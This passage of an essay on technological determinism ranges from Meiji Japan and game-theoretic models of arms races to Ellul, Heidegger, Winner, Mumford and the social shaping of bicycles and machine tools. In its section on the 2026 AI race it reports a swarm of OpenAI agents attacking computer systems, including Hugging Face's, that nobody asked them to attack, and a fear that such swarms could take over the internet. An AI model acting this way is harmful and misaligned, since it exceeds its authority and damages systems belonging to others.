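Japan is probably the clearest historical example. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships, two of them steamers, into the bay below Edo (now Tokyo) and demanded that Japan open its ports. The Tokugawa shogunate, which had restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, had no navy that could stop him. It signed a treaty the next year, and by 1858 it had accepted others that limited Japan's tariffs and exempted foreigners from the jurisdiction of its courts.

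The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū wanted to fight the Western powers. Satsuma exchanged fire with a British squadron in 1863, and Chōshū fought Western ships at Shimonoseki in 1863 and 1864. After seeing what modern guns could do, both domains bought Western weapons, and in 1868 their samurai led the overthrow of the shogunate. The new government, under the Meiji emperor, adopted the slogan "rich country, strong army". It abolished the domains in 1871, opened a railway in 1872, introduced conscription in 1873 and then took away the samurai's privileges. By 1905 Japan had defeated both China and Russia.

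This fits Dafoe's theory closely. Some of the people who most wanted to keep foreigners out concluded that they would have to become more like them, and members of the hereditary warrior class helped to abolish it. But the threat left many choices open. The Japanese modelled their navy on Britain's and their army first on France's and then on Germany's, and they built the new state around an emperor whose family had had little power for centuries. Competition gave them much stronger reasons to have a modern army than to have any particular constitution. A threat also does not guarantee a response. Qing China faced Western gunboats before Japan did, reformed less thoroughly, and lost a war to Japan in 1895.

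The international relations scholar Daniel McCarthy (2013), in *Technology and 'the international'*, argues that technological determinism operates because the world contains many political communities. He accepts that the old idea of technology developing outside history is discredited, but tries to keep what is true in determinism by reinterpreting it as a form of power in international politics. On this account, the compulsion Japan felt in 1853 came from the United States, which used steam warships to apply it. It also follows that a leading state has some choice about what others will have to match, while a state that is behind has very little. A world government might be able to refuse a technology that no country could refuse alone.

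Every cause in the Japanese case is social, but from inside Japan technology might as well have followed its own course.

Arguments from war need care, because people tend to credit the winner's weapons. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can fall into determinism without saying so, especially when they write about "military revolutions", and that soldiers and politicians often see technology as transformative. In May 1940, France and its allies had more tanks than Germany but still lost within six weeks, largely because the Germans concentrated their tanks and equipped most of them with radios. Dafoe's theory can accommodate this, since competition can select ways of organising an army as well as machines. But the more the outcome depends on organisation, the less the theory is about technology in Bimber's sense.

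### When restraint pays

Selection explains what happens over generations. Whether a government should adopt a technology now, though, depends on what it thinks its rivals will do. Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, shows when competition leaves no alternative.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to adopt a powerful but dangerous technology. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both adopt it, each gets 1. A country that holds back alone gets 0, because its rival can dominate it. The result depends on how much the lone adopter gains.

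| Payoff to a country that chooses to | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Adopt, if a lone lead is worth 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Adopt, if a lone lead is worth 2 | 2 | 1 |

If a lone lead is worth 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and adopting is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Adopting is better by 1, whatever *p* is. Both countries therefore adopt and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. More trust wouldn't help, because a country that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by adopting.

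If a lone lead is worth only 2, the game is a stag hunt. Adopting is now worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, and holding back is worth 3*p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one half. If both countries hold back, or both adopt, neither has a reason to change course alone. A government convinced that its rival will build the technology does better to build it too, so believing that the technology is inevitable can help make it so. In the prisoner's dilemma this belief makes no difference, because adopting is better whatever the rival does.

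Many cases lie between these two. If a lone lead is worth *T*, and *T* is below 3, holding back is the better choice only when *p* is greater than 1/(4 − *T*). A country must be 67 per cent sure that its rival will hold back when *T* is 2.5, and 91 per cent sure when *T* is 2.9. If *T* is 3 or more, holding back is never the better choice. So when a lone lead is tempting enough, a stag hunt is in practice not much easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma.

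Mutual restraint also becomes harder as the number of parties grows. In a stag hunt that needs everyone, the stag escapes if one hunter deserts. Suppose each party is 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others. With two parties, each faces only a 10 per cent risk that the other will adopt. With ten, the chance that all nine others hold back is only 39 per cent. At the payoffs of the stag hunt above, that is too low to justify holding back, so every party should adopt even though each of the others is individually trustworthy.

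A common government can change the game by penalizing anyone who adopts. If the penalty is worth more than 1, restraint is the better choice in either version, whatever the rival does. Companies within one country have a government that could impose such a penalty, but countries have no common government to do so, which is another form of McCarthy's point.

### The race to build AI

AI developers themselves now say that they are racing too fast. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked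 computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed "pacing", which he distinguished from halting. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. As a first step, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require government support. He then wanted some form of coordination with authoritarian states. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

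Other company heads quickly responded. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise about evaluators, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Both replies appear in an essay by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported them as support for slowing down. Altman also suggested that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

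But Amodei and Altman had promised to admit evaluators, not to slow down alone. Anthropic doesn't expect much from a pause by one company. It said such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing, according to a statement quoted at second hand in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay. A company that pauses alone is in the position of the lone restrainer, whose payoff is 0.

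*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) describes a race between companies within a country, nested inside a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules for the race between companies, saying that "if we slow down, China wins". Ending the race between countries would therefore take away the companies' best excuse.

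Landemore and Tang argue that the race between companies and the race between countries are both stag hunts. The stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one company or country can get by racing on. They think a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead "that might ruin everyone, the leader included", so a player that trusted its rivals would prefer to slow down with them. If so, the players need assurance that their rivals will slow down too, and no world authority has to force them. That assurance requires verification and a witness whom all the parties believe. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply thresholds the companies set, can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang would give the role of witness to a global citizens' assembly.

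The first argument for calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is what governments have said they want. On 26 September 2026 Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot". He also rejected cooperation with China, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Landemore and Tang's stag hunt argument requires that nobody prefers racing to cooperating, but Trump apparently does, at least if he meant what he said.

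Both players will adopt even if only one of them prefers to adopt whatever the other does. Suppose that a lone lead is worth 4 to the United States but only 2 to China. The United States adopts whatever China does. China would hold back if it could trust the United States to do the same, but it expects the United States to adopt, so it adopts too and gets 1 instead of 0. Better verification would only show China that the United States was adopting.

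China has its own reasons to refuse, since a slowdown that preserves everyone's position is worth more to the country in front. If mutual restraint is worth only 1.5 to the follower and a lone lead is worth 2, the follower should race even when it is certain the leader will hold back. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported that people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead. A spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering".

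Advocates of pacing have given them grounds for this suspicion. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party in AI. In September, Amodei presented pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing the American lead. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called for legal "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement and coordination with China, but also for continued controls on exports to China. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he said, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

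One defence of combining these aims is that a country with a year's lead can slow down for most of a year without losing it, and needs no one's trust to do so. But this is a different plan from the stag hunt. It lasts only as long as the lead does, it requires the leading country's own companies to slow down together, and it gives the country behind no reason to join in.

Whether countries face a prisoner's dilemma, however, depends largely on how dangerous they believe AI is. Trump also compared fears about AI to "hoaxes", and anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary will value a lone lead highly. People who think, as Amodei does, that uncontrolled systems could do catastrophic damage will value it much less, because the leader would be among the victims. Recursive self-improvement could make a lead decisive, but it could also make the leader's systems harder to control. Assurances from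 China would not sway a president who thinks the risk is a hoax, but a serious accident might.

The two governments' actions in September were also less hostile than their statements. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described one result of the summit. This is some evidence that both governments see a shared risk. It is weak evidence for a stag hunt, because rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would also want a channel for discussing safety, which requires almost no sacrifice and doesn't slow anyone down.

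The domestic race has produced a written agreement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves, and reported that Amodei called it only "a start". If the companies are in a stag hunt, a public promise may help, since each wants to believe the others. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they need a penalty, which the accord leaves to possible future laws.

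### Where the theory applies

Dafoe's mechanism works only under certain conditions, most obviously when societies compete hard. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined the spread of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries and about two hundred years. Countries adopted new technology faster when world power was less concentrated in a few states.

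Milner and Solstad explain this by domestic resistance to new technology. Established industries usually lobby against it, and governments tend to give in until a foreign threat makes falling behind seem worse than a fight with those industries. They quote Joseph Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten: "Either we do it, or we shall go under."

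These findings support a version of Dafoe's mechanism in which the pressure rises and falls. They concern how fast countries adopt technology, and a country that adopts tractors faster under pressure might still have managed without them. Two centuries contain only a few large shifts in the distribution of power, so other changes at the same times may explain part of the pattern. Competition also no longer eliminates many states, because countries have seldom conquered one another outright since 1945. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948. When the losing states survive, selection works mostly through imitation, and states can choose whom to copy and how much.

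The technology must also give a large and lasting advantage. If rivals can copy it within months, a country gains little from having it first and loses little by starting late, so its government can wait. But the first country to get a technology might instead be able to stop anyone else from getting it. The game would then end after one round, and repeated play is one of the few things that can lead rivals to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

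Suppose two countries play the prisoner's dilemma above every year, and each holds back until it catches the other cheating, after which it adopts the technology for good. A cheat gets 4 in the year before discovery and 1 every year afterwards, instead of a steady 3. Cheating brings no gain if both countries value next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's, which is not very demanding. The required figure rises to 58 per cent if a cheat can hide for two years, and to 80 per cent if it can hide for five. Restraint therefore depends heavily on whether rivals can see what the other is doing, which is why arms-control treaties so often provide for inspection.

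AI is hard to inspect because the same chips can train a new model or serve an old one to customers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of what an inspector might have to confirm: that a set of chips is only running models and not training them, that the model it runs has passed particular tests, or that a training run uses the code and data the parties agreed on. Amodo is building tools for this work, but some can check only one kind of claim, so it wants governments and companies to decide which claims matter most.

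In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to develop the ability to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, so that the two governments have that option if they ever want it.

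## The case that technology has escaped human purposes

Competition can force a technology on people who still know what they would have preferred. Several twentieth-century thinkers feared a different loss of control, in which people's purposes gradually change to suit their technology. That could happen in a country with no rivals, and most of its people might not notice.

### Weber and the iron cage

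The German sociologist Max Weber gave this fear its first influential form. He used the term "rationalization" for the growing role of calculation and control in social life. For example, merchants who had relied on experience began to keep double-entry accounts, and trained officials who followed written rules replaced lords who granted favours.

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), Weber traced part of this change to Puritans who worked hard and lived plainly for religious reasons. Their habits helped to build an economy that outlasted their faith. The Puritan wanted to work in a calling, Weber wrote, whereas his descendants have to. The preacher Richard Baxter had said that concern for worldly goods should lie on a saint's shoulders like a light cloak. Weber answered that the cloak had become an "iron cage". (That is his American translator's phrase. The German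 means something closer to a casing as hard as steel.)

In Weber's account, nobody has to intend the iron cage. A firm that refuses to calculate loses business to one that does, and a clerk who hates the office can resign but will probably end up in another. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Democratic Rationalization*, calls this theory the original argument against industrial democracy. If rational organisation means control from above, workers who object can appeal only to feeling or tradition. Machines play a fairly small part in the theory, since a tax office in 1904 needed little more than paper, ink and filing cabinets.

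### Ellul's argument

Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1964), first published in French in 1954, turned this into a much bleaker argument. Its subject, *technique*, includes the accounts and offices that Weber described.

Ellul begins by arguing that once someone can measure two methods, such as two ways of cutting a screw, the comparison settles which to use. In a passage that Langdon Winner quotes in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Ellul says that a person "can decide only in favor of the technique that gives the maximum efficiency". He denies that this is a choice, because a machine could do the same.

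Each technique also creates a need for others. A factory needs power, transport and punctual workers, and the workers need something to help them return the next day. Ellul describes a man whose employer has made the workplace clean and the work less physically tiring. He comes home with nervous fatigue instead, and feels that he has never made a decision that mattered. So he goes to the cinema, where he can imagine for an hour or two that he is the hero who kills the villain. Ellul counts amusement as another technique, one that makes the others bearable.

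Meanwhile, people lose sight of their ends. They assume they know what happiness or justice is and put all their effort into means, until the words no longer influence what they do. Ellul thought even comfort was losing its place as a goal, and pointed to the scientists who lived isolated in the desert at Los Alamos because their experiments were dangerous.

Finally, anyone who tries to regain control uses another technique to do it. Ellul considers two proposals. The first is to build machines that help people manage other machines, including "thinking machines" that correct their own errors as an automatic pilot does. He thinks these would only enlarge the system people were trying to master. The second is to find a new purpose for society. But engineers need a purpose they can calculate with, so experts would have to measure human needs and leave out whatever they couldn't measure. The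 resulting description of people would already suit technique. Ellul therefore thinks it is "vanity to pretend" that technique "can be checked or guided".

His point about measured needs is the most useful part of the argument and does not depend on the rest. A system can meet every need on its designers' list and still suit people badly, because the designers left out needs that were hard to measure. This is a good reason to distrust such lists, but it does not prove that nobody can control technology.

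Ellul's early readers had doubts of this kind. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, recounts a conference at which the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of an essay by Ellul but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Leo Marx later made a similar complaint about the word "technology". Ellul can partly answer that people perform every act in his argument, including measuring, building, managing and going to the cinema, but he still has to show that they could not act differently.

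### Heidegger and the river

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger located the problem in how things appear to people before they choose anything. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) he compared an old wooden bridge over the Rhine with a hydroelectric plant. The bridge joins the banks and leaves the river as it was. The people who run the plant see the Rhine as a supply of water pressure, which they turn into electricity for a grid that delivers it on demand. Even the river's scenery is stock for the tourist industry. Heidegger called things that appear in this way "standing-reserve" and the way of seeing them "enframing".

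People come to see themselves in the same way, as the phrase "human resources" suggests. In *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, Iain Thomson (2000) explains that they start to treat their own looks, moods and genes as material to improve. Heidegger thought the greatest danger was that people would lose the ability to understand themselves in any other way.

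This is what Heidegger meant by saying that the essence of technology is nothing technological. Someone who owns no machinery can still look at a forest and see only timber, and a ban on chainsaws would not change that. He also thought that no statesmen, scientists or leaders of industry could "brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age".

Heidegger's claim is hard to test, and the history behind it is questionable. The Roman writer Varro classed slaves as farm equipment that could speak, so the habit of seeing people as resources is much older than modern technology. Heidegger might answer that Varro's slaves were tools for a particular farm, whereas modern resources are available for any purpose. That difference is real, but it may be one of degree.

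### Winner on drift and sleepwalking

Winner learned a great deal from Ellul but was more careful about claiming inevitability. One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolts, reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought in a snowmobile for fishing trips, and herders soon adopted the machine because it let them round up their reindeer in a single operation. They gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals tame, so the reindeer went wild and only an organised party of snowmobiles could catch them. The herds also shrank, possibly because the chase strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, so they sold their stock and left herding, and a very equal society quickly became unequal.

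The Skolts had chosen a faster roundup, but nobody had chosen its other consequences. Winner suggests that "technological drift" may be a better name for this than determinism. Drift is a problem for democracies because they largely rely on people to organise in defence of their interests, and a family that was going to lose its herd could not have known this until it was too late to object. Winner jokingly calls a new kind of politics that begins only after the damage is done "barndoor closure".

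But unforeseen effects are nothing new, as Bimber objected, and Winner himself quotes a warning about them from Solon, the Athenian lawmaker of the sixth century BC. Winner adds the idea of "reverse adaptation" to explain what is special about modern technology. He defines it as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His examples include school tests, which were meant to measure education but changed what schools taught. A computer could mark multiple-choice answers but not essays, so American schools preparing pupils for college entrance tests had less reason to teach writing. Teachers told the testing organisation that schools would not value writing unless it was on the test.

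This case also shows that people can notice the problem. The College Board added a compulsory essay to its main test in 2005 as a correction, but made it optional in 2016 and dropped it for most students in 2021.

In a later essay, *Technologies as Forms of Life*, Winner described people as sleepwalking through such changes, which he called technological somnambulism. He gave three reasons. People think of a technology as a tool they can pick up and put down, so they ask whether it works rather than how it will change their lives. The people who make it are seldom the people who use it, so neither group sees the whole. And a technology changes ordinary routines gradually, until people are in effect living in a different world. Because people can become aware of these changes, Winner's position leaves more room for choice than Ellul's.

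### Mumford's bribe

Drift does not explain why people stay in arrangements they dislike. Lewis Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, thought that they stay because they are well rewarded. Mumford, an American historian and critic of cities, believed that two kinds of technology had coexisted for about five thousand years. Democratic technics are small in scale, and the craftsman or farmer who uses them stays in control. Authoritarian technics began with the first kings, who organised thousands of labourers into what he called human machines. These early systems relied on whips and forced labour, and they kept breaking down because the workers disobeyed.

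The modern version replaces many of those parts with automatic machinery and gives the remaining people a share of the goods. Mumford calls this a "magnificent bribe". Everyone may claim food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that few people could once have hoped for. In return they must ask for nothing the system doesn't provide and take everything it offers, in the amounts that suit the system.

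Mumford admits that the goods are real, which raises the question of how a bribe differs from a fair exchange. Most people would reasonably accept antibiotics on almost any terms. One test is whether someone can decline the offer and keep what they had before. If accepting a technology gradually destroys the alternatives, people's continued acceptance is poor evidence that they like the bargain.

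### How a town comes to need the car

The car shows how alternatives disappear. Suppose 10,000 people in a town travel to work. When they all take the bus, the journey takes 30 minutes, and driving on the empty roads would take 20. Each extra driver slows the traffic, including the buses, and leaves the bus company with less money to run a frequent service. Suppose each journey time rises steadily, by a total of 40 minutes, as the share of people driving goes from zero to 100%.

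| Share of people who drive | Journey by bus | Journey by car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| A quarter | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Half | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |
| All | 70 minutes | 60 minutes |

In a town where driving is always 10 minutes faster than taking the bus, everyone eventually drives, and the journey takes twice as long as it once did by bus. Early drivers gain, but once more than a quarter of the town drives, even the drivers are slower than bus passengers used to be. Few will notice their own part in this, because each new driver saves 10 minutes and adds only about a quarter of a second to everyone else's journey, a total of 40 minutes across the town.

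This is a prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 players, but the town's government could end it by charging enough for driving. A council that acted early would have solved an ordinary coordination problem, which can be explained without Ellul or Heidegger.

Waiting is dangerous because shops move to the edge of town, where parking is easy, and families buy houses that no bus passes. After twenty years the bus might take 70 minutes even if everyone returned to it, so the charge would no longer help. People now need a car to hold a job, so Weber's cloak has become a cage. The car has also brought traffic lights, driving tests, insurers and multi-storey car parks. When the roads fill up, engineers propose to widen them, much as Ellul would expect. They rate a street by the vehicles it can carry per hour, which is close to treating it as a stock of resources in Heidegger's sense.

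Winner's reverse adaptation has happened too. Residents who once wanted to get about now want a car. Many would vote against a council that threatened their driving, though they never voted for a town where they need to drive. The car's comfort and privacy also make Mumford's bribe easy to accept.

The example leaves out much of what cars are good for. Real drivers also got larger houses, farming families got easier access to hospitals, and many of these people would accept a longer commute in exchange. But their preference for driving can't show that they gained overall, because people in the imaginary town would truthfully say that the car beats the bus at every stage, even when everyone is worse off than before.

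### One kind of technology, or all of it

Feenberg thinks that pessimists such as Ellul and Heidegger mistake one historical kind of technology for technology as such. In his view, they describe the technology of the industrial West, which developed under managers and officials who wanted control. He thinks a society with different priorities could have built different technology, and he proposes that the people a technology affects should win changes to its design.

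He supports this with the British debate over the Factory Bill of 1844. Lord Ashley wanted to limit the hours of women and children. Factory owners replied that the machines required small workers, and that adults would do the same jobs less efficiently. Sir James Graham, the Home Secretary, warned that shorter hours would be "fatal" in the race with foreign competitors. Parliament did limit hours, and children eventually left the factories for school. They started work at an older age and with more skill, and engineers began designing machines for skilled adults. The need for small workers had come from one way of using the technology.

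Feenberg simplifies the history. The 1844 Act cut children's working day to about six and a half hours but lowered the minimum age from nine to eight, and child labour took decades more to disappear. His point still holds, because British industry kept growing throughout. That growth is also evidence against the claim that competition leaves no choice, at least where a reform costs less than its opponents say.

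His charge fits Ellul fairly well, since Ellul treats modern technique as a single thing. It does not fit Mumford, who distinguishes two kinds of technology and calls his essay a warning rather than a prediction. Mumford wanted cities that made better use of "a more efficient human agent: the walker".

Feenberg calls Heidegger an essentialist, someone who thinks technology has one permanent nature. Thomson replies that Heidegger explicitly rejected this sense of "essence". For Heidegger, the essence of technology is the way things make sense to people in the present age, and people in earlier ages understood things differently. His account is therefore historical, and perhaps closer to Feenberg's own view than to the one Feenberg attacks.

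Thomson also denies that Heidegger was a fatalist. Heidegger hoped for a new beginning in which people would stop treating everything as a resource. In the meantime he recommended *Gelassenheit*, or "letting-be", which means using devices while staying free enough to let go of them. Thomson's example is the Amish, who also use *Gelassenheit* to judge new devices. Some leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls won't interrupt time with other people. They may watch how a device affects the community for years before deciding whether to accept it. They have accepted high-tech electric barbecues but refused cars.

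Thomson is convincing about essentialism but less so about fatalism. Someone who expects a new age but thinks nobody can bring it about may have hope, but has little to offer a public that wants to make decisions. The Amish example supports Feenberg more than Thomson, because the Amish deliberate together and then act. Heidegger had little faith in that sort of process. He made speeches for Hitler in 1933 and 1934, and Thomson concedes that Heidegger's view of democracy was "excessively dim".

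Religious writers need not share this pessimism about reform. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on the condition of industrial workers. The earlier pope accepted that factories would remain, and argued that workers should have a living wage and be free to form associations. The choice of date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI similarly, as something whose terms people can still dispute, and his talk of safeguarding the person assumes that there is time to do it.

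### What could count against Ellul

The obvious evidence against Ellul would be a society that gave up an efficient method for a reason other than efficiency. But in the passage that Winner quotes, Ellul says that people abandon a method that has worked well only because they have found it less efficient "from another point of view". He could therefore say that the Amish refuse cars because cars are an inefficient way to hold a community together. He could also say that factory reform succeeded because rested adults produce more than exhausted children, and Feenberg himself reports that work became more intensive after the reform.

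This answer seriously weakens Ellul's theory. If "efficiency" can include a close community or a healthy childhood, it covers anything people might want, and the claim that it has driven out all other values becomes meaningless. To make the theory testable, Ellul has to define efficiency beforehand. If he measures it by output for a given amount of money or time, the Amish count against him, though they are few and live among people who make most of what they buy. The car may count against him too, since in a crowded city it moves fewer people along a street than buses do. Drivers choose it because it is faster for them, so the most efficient means for a person and for a city can differ.

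Ellul also discussed forecasts that could test his argument. In 1960 the weekly *L'Express* published what American and Soviet scientists expected of the year 2000. People would eat only synthetic food and receive knowledge through electronic signals to their nerves. Governments would forbid natural reproduction and breed from the "highest human types" by artificial insemination. The first two forecasts failed mainly because nobody knew how to do these things, so their failure is little evidence for or against his argument. The last is more awkward for him, because doctors had the technique well before 2000 and no government imposed it. But the scientists made the forecasts, so their failure is evidence only against the trend Ellul thought they revealed.

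Differences between places with the same technology are better evidence. Houston and Amsterdam have had access to much the same cars for over a century, but people in Amsterdam make a far larger share of their journeys by bicycle. Ellul could reply that traffic engineers plan both cities and count the journeys in both. That may be true, but he would be conceding a lot, because most residents would care more about whether a child can cycle to school than about whether engineers count the journeys.

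A weaker version of Ellul's theory would be easier to defend. Perhaps officials increasingly need a number to justify a decision, and people who object without one usually lose. Researchers could check this by recording what each side argued and who won in several decades of planning inquiries. If objectors who spoke only of beauty or neighbourliness won as often at the end of the period as at the beginning, Ellul would be wrong about the trend as well.

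## The case that people shape technology

People in Houston and Amsterdam use much the same cars in different ways. Social constructivists go further and argue that people also decide what the machines are.

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) proposed the best-known method for showing that people shape technology. They thought historians too often treat a technology's success as its own explanation. A later version of their paper, reprinted in Johnson's *Technology and Society*, gives the example of Bakelite, an early plastic. Histories of plastics tend to begin with Bakelite's excellent properties, as if these explained its success. But for about ten years after its inventor published the process in 1909, few chemists took much notice of it. Then in 1918 sellers dumped wartime stocks of phenol, one of its ingredients, and Bakelite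 became cheap enough to compete with celluloid. Pinch and Bijker want historians to explain successes and failures in the same way, without assuming that the successful technology was bound to succeed.

### One bicycle, several machines

Their main example is the bicycle. The usual bicycle of the 1870s was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, whose rider sat almost directly above a huge front wheel. The pedals were fixed to that wheel, so one turn of the pedals turned it once. A 56-inch wheel covered about 14.7 feet per turn and a 40-inch wheel about 10.5 feet, so the larger wheel was 40 per cent faster at the same rate of pedalling. But if the wheel hit a large stone, the rider usually went over the handlebars.

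Pinch and Bijker begin by looking for "relevant social groups", whose members all attach the same meaning to an object. Athletic young men valued the high-wheeler for sport, while older men and women mostly saw it as dangerous. Women were also expected to ride tricycles instead. In 1885 a magazine told one young woman that cycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church. A relevant group can also consist of people who don't ride, such as those who hated bicycles enough to throw stones at cyclists and push sticks into their wheels.

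Next they show that these groups disagreed about what the machine was, which they call interpretive flexibility. They describe the high-wheeler as two machines, a "macho machine" and an "unsafe machine", each of which led to its own line of designs. Makers who served sportsmen built bigger front wheels. Makers who worried about safety lowered the front wheel or moved the saddle back, and in 1879 Lawson's Bicyclette used a chain to drive the rear wheel. The Bicyclette was a commercial failure, although later histories present it as the obvious step towards the modern bicycle.

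Finally, they ask how the dispute reached "closure", the point at which the groups regard their problems as solved, whether or not an engineer would agree. Advertisers tried to end the dispute by promising "almost absolute safety" on the Facile, a bicycle that still placed its rider high and well forward. The air tyre, which John Dunlop patented in 1888 as a cure for vibration, did more to end it. Vibration troubled riders of small wheels but not sportsmen on large ones. The public laughed at the tyre's sausage shape, and engineers expected it to skid in mud. But cyclists using air tyres won races so easily that soon no serious racer used anything else. The sportsmen had accepted a cure for vibration because it solved a different problem, how to go faster. By 1898 everyone understood a "safety bicycle" to have low wheels, a diamond frame, a chain to the rear wheel and air tyres.

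In *The Social Construction of Technology*, Klein and Kleinman state what constructivists infer from such cases. Several designs can meet the same technical requirements, so whichever design emerged, "it could have been different", and social factors must have determined the choice.

That is a reasonable conclusion about the moment of choice, but it doesn't show that the losing designs would have remained competitive. A chain can turn a 28-inch wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, so the wheel travels as far as a 56-inch wheel does in one turn. After chains became good enough, the high-wheeler no longer had an advantage in speed to offset its danger, and a determinist could say that it was bound to disappear eventually. Pinch and Bijker answer that speed on a track is only one test of a bicycle, and that nothing obliged people to adopt that test. This is true, but once people had adopted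 it, the physical properties of the air tyre decided who won.

A later episode supports the constructivists better. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure used a recumbent bicycle to break the record for distance ridden in an hour. Recumbents let the rider lie back, which reduces wind resistance. The following year the sport's governing body excluded them from its races and records. Recumbents are awkward in traffic and on steep hills, so they might have remained rare anyway. But on the track, the faster design lost because the governing body had the authority to decide what counted as a bicycle.

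### Who programs the machine tool

Bicycle makers had to please thousands of customers, but the American engineers who automated machine tools after the Second World War had one customer who mattered more than the rest, the US Air Force. A machine tool, such as a lathe, cuts metal to shape, and until then a skilled machinist had guided it with levers and handles. The historian David Noble (1979) compares two ways of automating this work in *Social Choice in Machine Design*.

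In record-playback, which General Electric and others developed in 1946–47, a machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape produced identical parts. In numerical control, office staff turned an engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the cutter's path, and then into coded instructions on a tape. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, sold this idea to the Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a working machine in 1952. Numerical control was expected to remove the need for the machinist's skill, which record-playback still required to make the tape.

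Numerical control won, and Noble concedes it had practical advantages. Record-playback could not produce the most complex aircraft parts, which required movement along four or five axes, and numerical control promised larger savings on the jigs and templates that guide a cutter. The Air Force also spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959. At first only one toolmaker was interested enough to invest its own money, so the Air Force committed to buying, installing and maintaining more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories. It promoted a programming language, APT, that could handle five axes but needed a large computer and mathematically trained programmers. Many small workshops could not afford either, and Noble thinks APT held back simpler languages for a decade.

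But Noble argues that managers also wanted control over their workers. Machinists had long set their own pace, and in 1946 they led the biggest strike in General Electric's history. Record-playback was just as accurate for the parts it could make, yet customers who saw it showed little interest. One said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." An engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control moved control of the machine from the machinist to management, and asked, "why shouldn't we have it?"

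These remarks show that managers wanted control, but not that they chose numerical control for that reason. The Air Force needed complex wings and would probably have paid for numerical control even if every machinist had been docile. Noble's argument is more convincing for the simpler work of small firms, which never got the chance to buy record-playback. Even there, toolmakers had an obvious financial reason to concentrate on customers whose bills the government was paying. Cost and control are also hard to separate, because a manager may want control to save money. Noble resists treating them as one motive, because that would hide the difference between a machine that saves money by raising output and one that saves money by weakening a union.

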